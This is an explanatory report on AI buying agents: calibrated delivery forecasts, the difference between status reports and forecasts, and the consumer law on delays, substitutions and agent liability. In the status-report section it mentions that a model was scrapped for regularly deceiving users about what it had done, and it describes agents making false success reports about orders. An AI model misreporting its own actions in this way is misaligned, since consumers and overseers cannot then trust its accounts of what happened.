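# How AI buying agents should report uncertainty about delays, substitutions and failed orders

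## What a buying agent is and what it can be unsure about

A buying agent is an AI system that places orders or bookings for a consumer, whereas many shopping chatbots only make recommendations. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's guide to how UK consumer law applies to these tools, distinguishes agents that only assist a human, who still places the order, from agents that execute the purchase themselves. Buying agents are the second kind. The company that provides the agent is the operator, and it usually neither stocks nor ships the goods. The agent doesn't control any part of the intermediary chain between it and the consumer, which consists of marketplaces, sellers, warehouses and carriers (for travel, booking sites and hotels). Fulfillment is everything those parties do, from accepting the order to delivering it on time and as described.

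A consumer who lets an agent do the shopping also depends on it for news of the order. The agent therefore has to tell the consumer how likely the order is to arrive late, change or fail, and these estimates are only useful if they match how often these things happen.

A consumer might ask an agent to buy a gift that must arrive by Friday. The agent finds the gift listed by a third-party seller on a marketplace and orders it. The seller packs it and hands it to a carrier. Even this ordinary order depends on the marketplace, the seller and the carrier, and the agent controls none of them.

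### How the Friday gift can go wrong

The agent may pick the wrong size, enter an old address, choose shipping that arrives too late, or get stuck at the payment page and never place the order. Even if the agent orders correctly, the seller may be out of stock because the listing was out of date, or may send a substitute, such as the same item in another color. The seller may dispatch the item late, or the carrier may be slow. The seller, the marketplace or a fraud check may also cancel the order, possibly days after the agent reported that it was successful.

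Execution uncertainty is doubt about whether the agent has placed, or will place, the right order. Chain uncertainty is doubt about whether the other parties will deliver a correctly placed order. Hotel bookings and grocery orders have close equivalents of each failure:

| Failure | Gift by Friday | Hotel booking | Grocery order | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order, or none | Wrong size, address or shipping speed | Wrong dates or room type | Wrong pack size or delivery slot | Execution |
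| No stock | Seller has run out | Hotel has overbooked | Shelf is empty | Chain |
| Substitute | Another color or model | Another room type or a nearby hotel | Another brand | Chain |
| Late dispatch | Seller packs it late | Booking site passes the reservation on late | Store picks the order late | Chain |
| Late arrival | Carrier is slow | Room is not ready at check-in | Driver misses the slot | Chain |
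| Cancellation | Seller or marketplace cancels | Hotel or booking site cancels | Store cancels the order | Chain |

The consumer often can't tell from the delivery alone which kind of failure has occurred. A gift that arrives on Monday may have been held at a carrier's depot over the weekend, or the agent may have chosen slow shipping. Substitutions are ambiguous in the same way. An agent that can't find the blue item and orders the green one without telling the consumer has made an execution error, even though the parcel may look the same as if the merchant had made the swap. A workable test is whether the merchant received the order that the consumer wanted. If it did, any later problem arose in the supply chain.

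Fraud checks can cause both execution failures and chain failures. OpenAI has warned that risk systems can mistake legitimate agent purchases for fraud and decline or cancel them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). A decline at checkout counts as an execution failure because no order exists. If the agent places the order correctly and it is cancelled later, that counts as a chain failure, even if the order looked suspicious only because an agent placed it.

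I would not bother with the distinction if the remedies were the same, but they differ.

 An agent can shrink execution uncertainty by its own effort: it can reread the basket before paying, check the address, or ask the consumer about the size. No amount of rereading makes a carrier faster. Against chain uncertainty the agent can only choose differently (another seller, a faster service) or warn the consumer. The two also multiply:

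P(right gift by Friday) = P(agent places the right order) × P(chain delivers on time, given the right order)

An agent that only passes on the seller's delivery estimate leaves out the chance that it has made a mistake itself, which seems too large to ignore. In the fall of 2026, the card network Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips per agent. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Because that figure includes suggestions, the share that ended in the right order may be lower. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. The test covered only three products, which is too few to apply the figure to groceries or hotels.

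### Buying services in late 2026

Agents reach merchants through a browser or a direct link. In a browser, the agent opens the merchant's website, reads the pages, fills in the forms and clicks, much as a person would. Over a direct link, it exchanges structured messages with the merchant's own systems. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google launched in January 2026, provides such a link. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an agent can use it to find products, fill a cart, pay and track the order without a custom connection to each shop.

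OpenAI's agents, called dots, can sign in to websites and make purchases there. They pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, and the agent pays with a substitute card number. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Wallet was first available to US subscribers on the Pro plan and reached those on the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. Older accounts of buying inside ChatGPT usually describe Instant Checkout, a different service that OpenAI retired in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it.

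Google uses both routes. Its direct checkout, built on UCP, works inside AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) describes its reach as of December 1. Canada got direct checkout in early November with a few merchants, which Quintet (2026) names in *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada*. The task mode of Google's Gemini app instead signs in to websites with stored passwords. Google made it free in six countries on November 17 and began offering card payments through it in the US. Google acknowledges that the agent can make mistakes and that users must sometimes complete the last step themselves (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

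Google began rolling out hotel checkout with ten US booking partners in late August. Travelers still buy flights on the airline's site or another booking site, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*. The grocery delivery company Instacart offered direct checkout in a ChatGPT app as of March, when Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) found no other retailer doing so. Amazon's Buy For Me tool sends the shopper's payment and address details to outside merchants, as FPF's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains.

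Whether an outside agent can buy the Friday gift at all depends on the marketplace. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks agents other than its own. A US appeals court had already lifted an order that kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping tool off Amazon, and it left that ruling in place in September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). A court win evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can complete a purchase. In November, United Airlines said it would also block agents from booking.

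A direct link should reduce execution uncertainty, because the agent has fewer pages to misread. It does little to reduce chain uncertainty, because sending the order as a structured message doesn't change what the seller has in stock. Google's Universal Cart, for example, holds goods from several retailers, but each retailer remains the seller and handles confirmations and support (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*).

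### Measuring whether the probabilities are right

Suppose the agent gives the gift a 90% chance of arriving by Friday, and it arrives on Saturday. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and this was the one order in ten expected to be late. A single order can't show which, so every measure of how good the agent's probabilities are needs a batch of orders.

A buying agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the orders it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. It is overconfident if its stated probabilities of success are higher, on average, than the observed success rate. For example, if an agent gives each of ten orders a 90% chance of arriving on time and seven do, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

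The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a lower score is better. Each of the seven on-time orders contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three late ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the agent had given all ten orders a 70% chance, the score would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

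The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. The remaining 0.21 comes from giving every order the same number when some arrive and some don't, and changing that number can't remove it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the gap between stated confidence and observed success. It is the average of that gap across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities, with larger groups counting for more. The agent that gave 90% throughout has an ECE of 0.20, and the agent that gave 70% throughout has a perfect ECE of zero. The second agent is still not much help to someone with a gift to deliver, because its estimates don't distinguish safe orders from risky ones.

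That ability is called discrimination, and it means giving higher probabilities to orders that succeed than to orders that fail. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen successful order a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that gives every order the same probability scores 0.5.

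Another agent might give 90% to the seven orders that arrive on time and 20% to the three that don't. Its AUROC is 1, and its Brier score is 0.019, far better than the 0.21 of the agent that repeated 70%. But its ECE is worse, at 0.13, because all of its 90% orders arrived and none of its 20% orders did. Most consumers would happily accept that calibration error in exchange for knowing which three gifts to buy elsewhere. An operator that published only the agent's ECE would hide this advantage.

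Ten orders are too few to judge a real agent. Even if each order independently had a 90% chance of arriving on time, seven or fewer would do so in about 7% of batches of ten.

### Forecasts and status reports

A buying agent may say "the order was placed" and "it will likely arrive by Friday" in the same message, but the two claims need different evidence.

The sentence about Friday is a forecast. Friday's delivery hasn't happened yet, so the agent has to reason from what happened to comparable orders, such as those with the same seller and carrier, perhaps in the same week of December. A probability is the natural way to express the result, and the measures above can test it once the outcomes of enough orders are known.

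The sentence about the order is a status report. The merchant either has the order or doesn't, and the evidence is a record from someone in a position to know, such as an order number from the merchant or an entry in the consumer's order history. The agent's own account of what it did is much weaker evidence. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI built dots on GPT-6 Astra instead, which it describes as much better aligned. An agent can also misreport an order by mistake. It might click the payment button, see the page freeze, and wrongly conclude that the purchase went through. If it then reports success without checking, it has made a false success report. The term also covers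 claims of success made without evidence.

A record of one step in an order may not show that the next step has happened. Each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record is good evidence of permission, but it doesn't show that the merchant accepted the order. The merchant's confirmation doesn't show that the seller has packed the gift. A carrier's first scan of the parcel shows that the gift has left the seller, but its arrival time is still a forecast.

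When the payment page freezes, the agent should check with the merchant whether the order exists, rather than report that it has "most likely" gone through. The merchant already has the answer, and the consumer may need it to avoid buying the gift twice. Until the agent has checked, it should report that it does not know whether the order exists. If 98% of an agent's checkouts succeed and it reports success every time without checking, one consumer in fifty will be waiting for a gift that was never ordered, and may not find out until Friday.

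## What the law requires consumers to be told about delivery

Laws that predate AI buying agents require sellers to tell buyers certain things about delivery. A US seller needs evidence for a shipping date before advertising it, and must contact the buyer if it can't meet that date. Sellers in the European Union and the United Kingdom must deliver by the time they agreed with the buyer, who can sometimes cancel as soon as they miss it. These duties apply to sellers, and may or may not also apply to the operator of a buying agent. The agent needs to account for them either way, because they determine which warnings it can expect from the seller and what the consumer can do about a late order.

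### The evidence a US seller needs for a shipping date

The main US rule is the Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule (16 CFR Part 435), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1975. The FTC's *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule* (2014) amended it and added the internet to its name. CustomsMobile's *§ 435.1* shows that the rule was still in force in February 2026. A few months earlier, the FTC (2025) had asked for three more years of clearance for the rule's paperwork.

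The rule applies to most goods that people order online, including the Friday gift. It exempts seeds and growing plants, such as a potted orchid, and doesn't cover services such as hotel stays. It also seems to apply when an agent places the order, because the definition of a telephone order includes calls in which a machine speaks, and the definition of an internet order doesn't require a human to submit it.

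The FTC's merchandise rule has a serious limit for buyers with a deadline because its detailed duties concern dispatch rather than arrival. *Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise* (2022), the official text of the rule, defines shipment as physically placing the goods in the carrier's possession. A seller who hands over a gift on the promised shipping day has complied, even if the carrier then takes two weeks to deliver it. A false claim about arrival can still break the general US ban on deceptive practices.

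A seller may not solicit an order unless it has a "reasonable basis" to expect that it can ship within the time it states. In a guide for businesses, FTC staff define this as information that would satisfy "a reasonable and prudent businessperson, acting in good faith" that the statement is true. The seller must have this information when it makes the claim. Staff consider whether the seller anticipated demand and has enough stock to meet it. They also consider whether its fulfillment system can handle the whole season's orders at once, since a seller with enough stock in December may still have too few packers to ship on time.

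Sellers don't strictly have to keep records. But if the FTC sues and a seller can't document the systems it uses to ship on time, the rule presumes that the seller had no reasonable basis for expecting to ship on time unless it proves otherwise.

A seller that states no shipping time has 30 days to ship, counted from when it receives the payment and all the details it needs, or 50 days if the buyer applies to it for credit with the order. A later statement about shipping time replaces an earlier one, so if an advertisement gives no date and a sales representative then promises 72 hours, the seller has 72 hours. An agent should therefore save the date it sees at checkout, which may differ from the one in the original listing.

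The FTC also holds the seller liable for delays caused by other companies in the supply chain, such as a warehouse or a drop-shipper (a supplier that sends goods straight to the buyer), because the seller chose the supplier and made the promise. FTC staff suggest that sellers place test orders with their warehouses to see how long fulfillment takes.

### Delay notices and silence

A seller that learns it can't ship on time must offer the buyer a choice between accepting the delay and cancelling for a full refund. It must make the offer within a reasonable time of finding out, and no later than the original shipping deadline. With the offer, the seller must give a new shipping date or, if it doesn't have one, say so and explain the cause of the delay.

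Many buyers won't answer, and the effect of their silence depends on the length of the delay. If the first notice gives a new date no more than 30 days after the original deadline, silence counts as consent to wait until then. If the new date is later or unknown, silence cancels the order unless the seller ships within 30 days of the original deadline. A seller that will also miss the revised date must send another notice, and silence then cancels the order, however short the new delay.

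Suppose the gift has to arrive by Friday, December 18, 2026. The agent orders it on Monday, December 7, from a listing that promises shipment within two days. On December 9 the seller discovers that the shelf is empty. The seller's duties, and the effect of the consumer's silence, depend on what happens next:

| Seller's situation | What the seller must do | If the consumer doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
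| It can ship by December 21 | Send a notice with the new date by December 9 | The order stands until December 21 |
| It doesn't know when it can ship | Send a notice with the reason by December 9 | The seller cancels if it hasn't shipped by January 8 |
| It gave December 21 as the new date and now can't meet it | Send a second notice by December 21 | The seller cancels if it hasn't shipped by December 21 |
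| It will never have the item | Cancel and refund promptly | No reply needed |
| It neither ships nor sends a notice by December 9 | Cancel and refund | No reply needed |

A seller in the first row has followed the rule, but the gift will still not arrive by Friday. The delay notice may also go to an inbox that only the agent reads. If the agent doesn't pass it on, the consumer has legally agreed to a late delivery without knowing about the delay.

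Without a promised shipping time, the seller would have until January 6 to hand the gift to a carrier. Delays can be much longer. In an example from the FTC staff guide, a customer orders on July 1 and ignores two notices, and the seller doesn't have to cancel until August 30.

After a cancellation, the seller has seven working days to send the refund for most payment methods. If the seller itself gave the consumer credit, it has one billing cycle. If the order lapses on December 21, the refund may not go out until New Year's Eve, so the consumer may have to buy a second gift before getting back the money for the first. The refund can't be store credit, and it includes shipping charges if the seller ships nothing.

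The FTC alleged that the online clothing retailer Fashion Nova violated both the notice and the refund requirements. The company advertised "2-Day Shipping" and "Expect Your Items Quick!", but according to the FTC, it regularly shipped late, didn't properly offer customers the chance to cancel, and sent gift cards instead of refunds for some items it never shipped. In 2020 Fashion Nova agreed to pay $9.3 million, including $7.04 million for refunds through the FTC and $2.26 million for refunds it would make directly. The FTC (2020) described this as the largest settlement in a case of its kind.

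### Substitutes under the US rule

A seller that has run out of an item may refund the money or ask the buyer to wait. It may send something "materially different" only if the buyer expressly agreed beforehand, even if the substitute is of equal or better quality. FTC staff count differences in color, style, design and fabric as material, as well as differences in any feature that the advertisement mentions or depicts, so a seller needs consent to send a green item in place of a blue one.

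A buyer can consent to substitutions through a setting they barely notice. Grocery sites commonly let customers choose at checkout whether to accept them. An agent that selects this option has probably given the store permission that the consumer never knowingly gave. The store may then lawfully send another brand of oat milk, and the consumer has weaker grounds for complaint.

### Delivery dates in the EU

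EU law regulates delivery itself, so it suits the Friday gift much better. Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) requires a seller to state, before the consumer enters the contract, the time by which it undertakes to deliver. That time becomes part of the contract, and the parties can change it only by express agreement. An email with a later date therefore shouldn't move the deadline if the consumer doesn't answer it, though in the US it often would.

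The product's main characteristics also become part of the contract, so replacing a blue item with a green one requires express agreement. A 1997 directive let member states allow equivalent substitutes if the contract provided for them, but the current directive has no such provision.

An agent can easily miss the delivery time. The directive requires sellers to display the price and main characteristics, but not the delivery time, directly before the consumer places the order, so the agent may have to look for it on an earlier page. The delivery time is also missing from the shorter list of details that sellers must give through a medium with little space or time, which could include a voice call.

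If the parties haven't agreed on a time, Article 18 requires delivery without undue delay and within 30 days of the contract. A consumer whose order is late normally has to give the seller an additional period "appropriate to the circumstances", and can end the contract only if the seller misses that deadline too. If the order is a birthday or Christmas gift, the occasion may pass during the extra period.

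The consumer can skip the extra period if the seller refuses to deliver, if delivery on time is essential in the circumstances, or if the consumer told the seller before the contract was made that delivery by a certain date was essential. For the Friday gift, an agent can therefore tell the seller in writing, before it pays, that delivery by the deadline is essential. If the seller has agreed to deliver by December 18 and doesn't, the consumer can then cancel on Saturday and get a full refund. Without the message, the consumer would have to argue that the circumstances made the date essential, which is easier for a wedding dress than for a scarf. If the seller has only promised delivery by December 22, though, a note in a comment box probably won't commit it to the 18th.

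Under Article 20, the seller bears the risk of loss in transit until the consumer, or someone the consumer has chosen, has the goods. The exception is when the consumer hires a carrier that the seller did not offer. An agent that books its own courier to save a day could therefore leave the consumer with the loss if the parcel disappears.

These rules don't apply if the seller is a private individual. Online marketplaces must say whether a third-party seller is a trader, based on the seller's own declaration. If the seller isn't a trader, the marketplace must warn that EU consumer rights don't apply to the contract. An agent comparing two offers for the same scarf should treat that warning as part of the risk.

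### Misleading claims and undisclosed doubts

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose original 2005 text is on EUR-Lex, covers what sellers say and leave out. Article 6 prohibits false statements, and true ones presented in a way likely to deceive the average consumer, if they are likely to change the consumer's decision about a transaction. The subjects it lists include availability and delivery. The most recent amendment, which concerned the green transition, began to apply on September 27, 2026, according to the European Commission.

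The directive also covers messages the seller sends after the sale, because deciding to keep a product or to use a contractual right counts as a transactional decision. If a seller writes that the gift is "on its way" while it is still in the warehouse, and the consumer decides not to cancel as a result, the message could be a misleading action.

Under Article 7, a seller acts unfairly if it omits material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or giving it too late or in unclear terms also counts as an omission. A seller that holds back a delivery warning until after payment could therefore be acting unfairly.

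Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, without any need to show that they affected anyone's decision. Under point 5, a seller that offers a product at a stated price must disclose any reasonable grounds it has for believing that it won't be able to supply the product, or an equivalent, at that price for a reasonable period and in reasonable quantities. What is reasonable depends on the product and the scale of the advertising. The usual case is bait advertising, such as when a shop advertises a half-price television nationwide but has only six in stock.

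Point 5 comes close to a duty to report doubt, but it covers less than a buying agent would need. It concerns supply, so it doesn't cover a seller that has the gift in stock but expects to deliver it late. Nor does it cover a seller that can provide an equivalent, even if the consumer wanted the original. It also applies only to grounds for believing that supply *will* fail, so a seller that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of running out may have nothing to disclose.

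### The UK versions

The UK kept much of this law after leaving the EU. Section 28 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has the same 30-day default and the same basic remedy. The consumer must usually give the seller a further reasonable period to deliver, but can end the contract at once if the seller refuses to deliver or if the original date was essential. As in the EU, telling the seller about the date before the contract makes it essential, so the agent's written message about Friday is equally useful in the UK.

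The UK's unfair-practices rules are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* places them in Part 4, Chapter 1. In April 2025 they replaced regulations from 2008, and they still ban bait advertising.

The Act is stricter on omissions than the EU directive. If a trader leaves material information out of an invitation to purchase, the practice is unfair whether or not the omission would have changed the average consumer's decision. The CMA can also find a company in breach of the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

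### Flights and package holidays

Travel law is mostly about what happens after a cancellation. Under a 2024 US Department of Transportation rule, passengers can get a refund if an airline cancels or significantly changes a flight and they don't accept the alternative. A flight counts as significantly changed if it arrives at least three hours late, or six hours for international flights. In September 2025 the department dropped a plan for cash compensation for delays and said it would reconsider which disruptions should lead to a refund.

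In the EU, Regulation 261/2004 gives passengers on a cancelled flight a choice between a refund and another route. They can usually also claim €250 to €600 if the airline gave less than two weeks' notice, unless extraordinary circumstances caused the cancellation. Passengers who arrive three or more hours late can also claim compensation. EU governments agreed in June 2025 to push for a threshold of four or six hours, depending on distance, and the European Parliament voted in January 2026 to keep it at three. Because the US and EU rules are both under review, an agent should look up the current threshold each time it books.

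The EU's Package Travel Directive (2015/2302) requires a notice similar to the American delay notice. An organizer that has to make a significant change to a package before departure must tell the traveler without undue delay, and the traveler can accept the change or cancel without a fee. The notice must set a reasonable period for a reply and explain any consequences under national law of not replying. As with the American notice, an agent that doesn't pass it on may end up making the traveler's choice. EU lawmakers were negotiating amendments to the directive in 2025.

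Under 14 CFR 234.11, the larger US airlines must show on their websites how often each domestic flight arrived on time in the previous month, and how often it was more than 30 minutes late. They must also show the flight's cancellation rate if it was 5% or more. November's figures may be a poor guide to the week before Christmas, but they give an agent a starting estimate. The merchandise rule doesn't require sellers to publish any such figures.

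### How far the rules require calibration

The "reasonable basis" standard is weaker than calibration. The seller needs evidence that it can meet the date, but the rule doesn't specify how often the seller must succeed. If two sellers promise shipment in two days, and one meets that promise 99% of the time and the other 90%, consumers see the same promise even though the second seller is ten times as likely to ship late.

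The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against GOAT, an online marketplace for sneakers and clothing, gives some idea of what on-time shipping rate the agency considers too low. GOAT told buyers that its faster "Instant" orders would ship the same day if placed by 11 a.m. Pacific time on a weekday, but only 63% did. Buyers paid $25 extra for next-day service, and GOAT shipped more than 16% of these orders on the second business day or later. The figures came from a random sample of a million orders between July 2019 and August 2022.

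If each promise is read as a 100% probability, the same-day figure was too high by 37 percentage points and the next-day figure by more than 16. The FTC alleged that GOAT had no reasonable basis for either, so in the agency's view a success rate of just under 84% didn't support an unqualified promise. Because GOAT settled, no court had to decide how high the rate should have been, so that rate isn't a legal threshold. The FTC also alleged that GOAT hadn't offered buyers the required choice between waiting and cancelling. The FTC announced that GOAT had to pay $2,013,527 for refunds under the settlement.

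GOAT might have been more honest if it had advertised that 63% of these orders ship the same day, but that wouldn't necessarily have reduced its duties. In their guide, FTC staff say that a seller who advertises shipment in 48 hours "most of the time" must ship or send a delay notice within 48 hours *every* time, because reasonable consumers will infer that their own orders will ship in 48 hours. This is a sensible way to protect buyers from evasive wording, but it gives sellers little reason to publish accurate odds, since an honest percentage may be held to the same standard as a flat promise.

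A seller can comply with the rule much more easily by promising a later date. Suppose it ships half of its orders within two days, 90% within five and almost all within ten. It can promise ten days and hardly ever break the rule, or state no time and have 30 days to ship. In *Challenges Shipping on Time Because of COVID-19*, a note to clients during the pandemic, the law firm Kelley Drye pointed out that companies might choose a later date than they would normally expect.

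A shopper who needs a gift to ship within five days would not be told that there is a 90% chance it will. Padded dates also make it harder to check later how accurate the promises were.

The US rule therefore penalizes sellers for overconfidence, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but not for excessive caution. It also doesn't require them to tell buyers about growing doubt, because a seller owes a delay notice only once it is unable to ship on time. If a supplier's problem cuts the chance of shipping on time from 95% to 50%, the seller doesn't yet owe a notice, and the buyer may hear nothing while there is still time to shop elsewhere.

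The EU rule on misleading omissions could require sellers to disclose more. Suppose a seller knows that 40% of its December orders arrive late but still advertises delivery by Friday. Many people buying a gift would go elsewhere if they knew, which is a good argument that the late rate is material information. But the test concerns the average consumer, who may not have a deadline. For an invitation to purchase, Article 7 also automatically treats delivery arrangements as material only if they fall short of professional diligence. A regulator could plausibly win the case at 40% but would find it much harder at 10%, even though a buyer with a Friday deadline may want to know about a 10% risk.

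A trader that claims "94% of our orders arrived on time last December" needs the delivery records to back it up. Article 12 of the directive lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims, and treat them as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak.

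## Who is responsible for what the agent says

The delivery rules bind sellers, but a consumer who buys through an agent may never read anything the seller wrote. If the agent reports that a gift will arrive by Friday and it arrives on Monday, who is responsible for that message depends mainly on who runs the agent. Some sellers run agents on their own websites. A marketplace may run one that buys from its third-party sellers or, like Amazon's Buy For Me, from outside merchants. An independent operator, such as OpenAI with its dots, provides an agent that buys from merchants the operator neither owns nor hosts.

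The same distinction affects what happens when the seller reports a delay and the agent never passes it on. The law then has to treat the consumer as informed or not. These are the likely answers:

| Who runs the agent | Who answers for a wrong statement about delivery | Does telling the agent count as telling the consumer? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | The seller | No, because the seller has only informed itself |
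| A marketplace | The marketplace for its own statements, the seller for dates it supplied | Doubtful, because the agent may be working for both sides |
| An independent operator | The operator for its own statements, the seller for dates it supplied | Often yes, if the consumer lets the agent receive messages about the order |

Only the first row is reasonably settled.

### When the seller runs the agent

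The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, decided in February 2024. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already traveled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt took the trip, applied in time and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

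To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

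The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a statement that was easy to disprove, since the airline's policy was on record. A forecast is harder to disprove because one late parcel doesn't show that it was wrong. The consumer would probably need the results of hundreds of similar orders, which the seller holds.

The UK regulator, the CMA, also treats a business as responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It set this out in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance published on March 9, 2026. A shop that licenses a chatbot therefore can't blame the supplier for a wrong delivery date. The CMA expects the shop to check how the supplier trained the agent, test it before launch and have people review its answers regularly. If the agent keeps getting things wrong, the shop should correct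 it quickly, especially if the agent deals with many customers. The CMA also warns businesses not to overstate what an agent can do. The law firm Cripps points out that the guidance has no statutory footing but shows how the CMA intends to enforce the law.

### When the agent works for the buyer

The CMA wrote this guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers. Its examples are a marketing campaign, refund requests, customer service and a deal comparison service, and the agent doesn't place an order for the consumer in any of them. The closest example is the comparison service, where the agent asks for the customer's preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business must disclose how much of the market it searched, any limits of the results and any links with suppliers.

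On the same day, the CMA published a research report on agentic AI and consumers. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the regulator's position is that agents could save people time and effort, but that errors have greater consequences as agents gain autonomy, and that personalized support can turn into manipulation.

An independent operator is still a business, and the person using its agent is its customer, so the employee principle should cover what the agent reports to that person. The principle doesn't settle who is responsible when the agent passes on information from someone else.

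When the seller's page promises delivery by December 18 and the agent repeats the date, the seller is responsible if the date is wrong. If the page gives a range of December 17 to 21 and the agent shortens it to "by Friday", the seller told the truth and the operator's agent introduced the error. An operator whose agent adds its own estimate, such as a 95% chance of arriving by Friday, should be responsible for that estimate, even if it rests mostly on the seller's data. Responsibility is harder to assign when an operator passes on the seller's date while its own records show that this seller is late with one order in three, because the date came from the seller but the operator left out what the consumer most needed to know.

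Marketplaces are often in that position because they hold records on every seller they host. Hosting other companies' goods doesn't necessarily protect them, either. The FTC pursued GOAT, a marketplace, over shipping promises that GOAT itself made.

The general US rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so an operator can't defend a false delivery date by showing that no employee wrote it.

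The FTC also expects evidence for claims about how accurate an AI product is. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent tests. The same standard should apply to an operator that advertises the accuracy of its delivery forecasts.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the person waiting for the gift has to rely on state consumer law or on a contract. An operator might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. That defense is somewhat plausible if the agent merely repeats a seller's date, but much less so if the operator's own model produced the estimate. For flights, the Department of Transportation enforces a separate ban on deceptive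 practices by airlines and ticket agents, and an operator that sells tickets may count as a ticket agent.

### Telling the agent and telling the consumer

American agency law often treats a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) as knowing what the agent knows. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the common law that courts often follow, treats notice to an agent with authority to receive it as notice to the principal (section 5.02). Section 5.03 extends this to facts the agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. An exception for agents secretly working against the principal might help a consumer whose marketplace agent suppressed bad news to protect a sale.

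These rules concern human and corporate agents, but a statute leads to nearly the same result for software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, by FPF's count. Under section 15, a person receives an electronic message once it enters a system they use for such messages and can retrieve it from, even if no individual knows it is there. So if a consumer gives the shop an address that only the agent monitors, the consumer has probably received the delay notice as soon as the agent has.

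It is less certain that this satisfies the FTC's merchandise rule, which requires the seller to offer the buyer the choice "clearly and conspicuously". But a seller that used the address the buyer gave has a good argument that it complied.

If the law treats the consumer as informed, somebody should have a duty to actually inform the consumer. Section 8.11 of the Restatement imposes this duty on human agents. They must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, have reason to know or should know, when those facts are material to their duties or they have reason to know that the principal would want to hear them. They don't have to if it would breach a superior duty to someone else, and the principal can excuse them from reporting certain kinds of facts.

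Such a duty would suit a buying agent well because it applies even before the seller has missed a deadline or given up hope of meeting it. A human assistant who learned on Wednesday that the seller's warehouse had flooded would have to tell the person with the Friday deadline, even if the seller still hoped to ship. Section 8.11 covers facts. Probabilities don't quite count, but the share of orders that the seller shipped late last December does, as does the absence of a carrier scan two days after the promised dispatch.

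Software can't owe this duty. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it, and a person in this sense must be able to hold rights and obligations. A comment to section 1.04 describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the persons who use them. A program also has no money to pay damages, so a duty that bound only the program wouldn't help the consumer.

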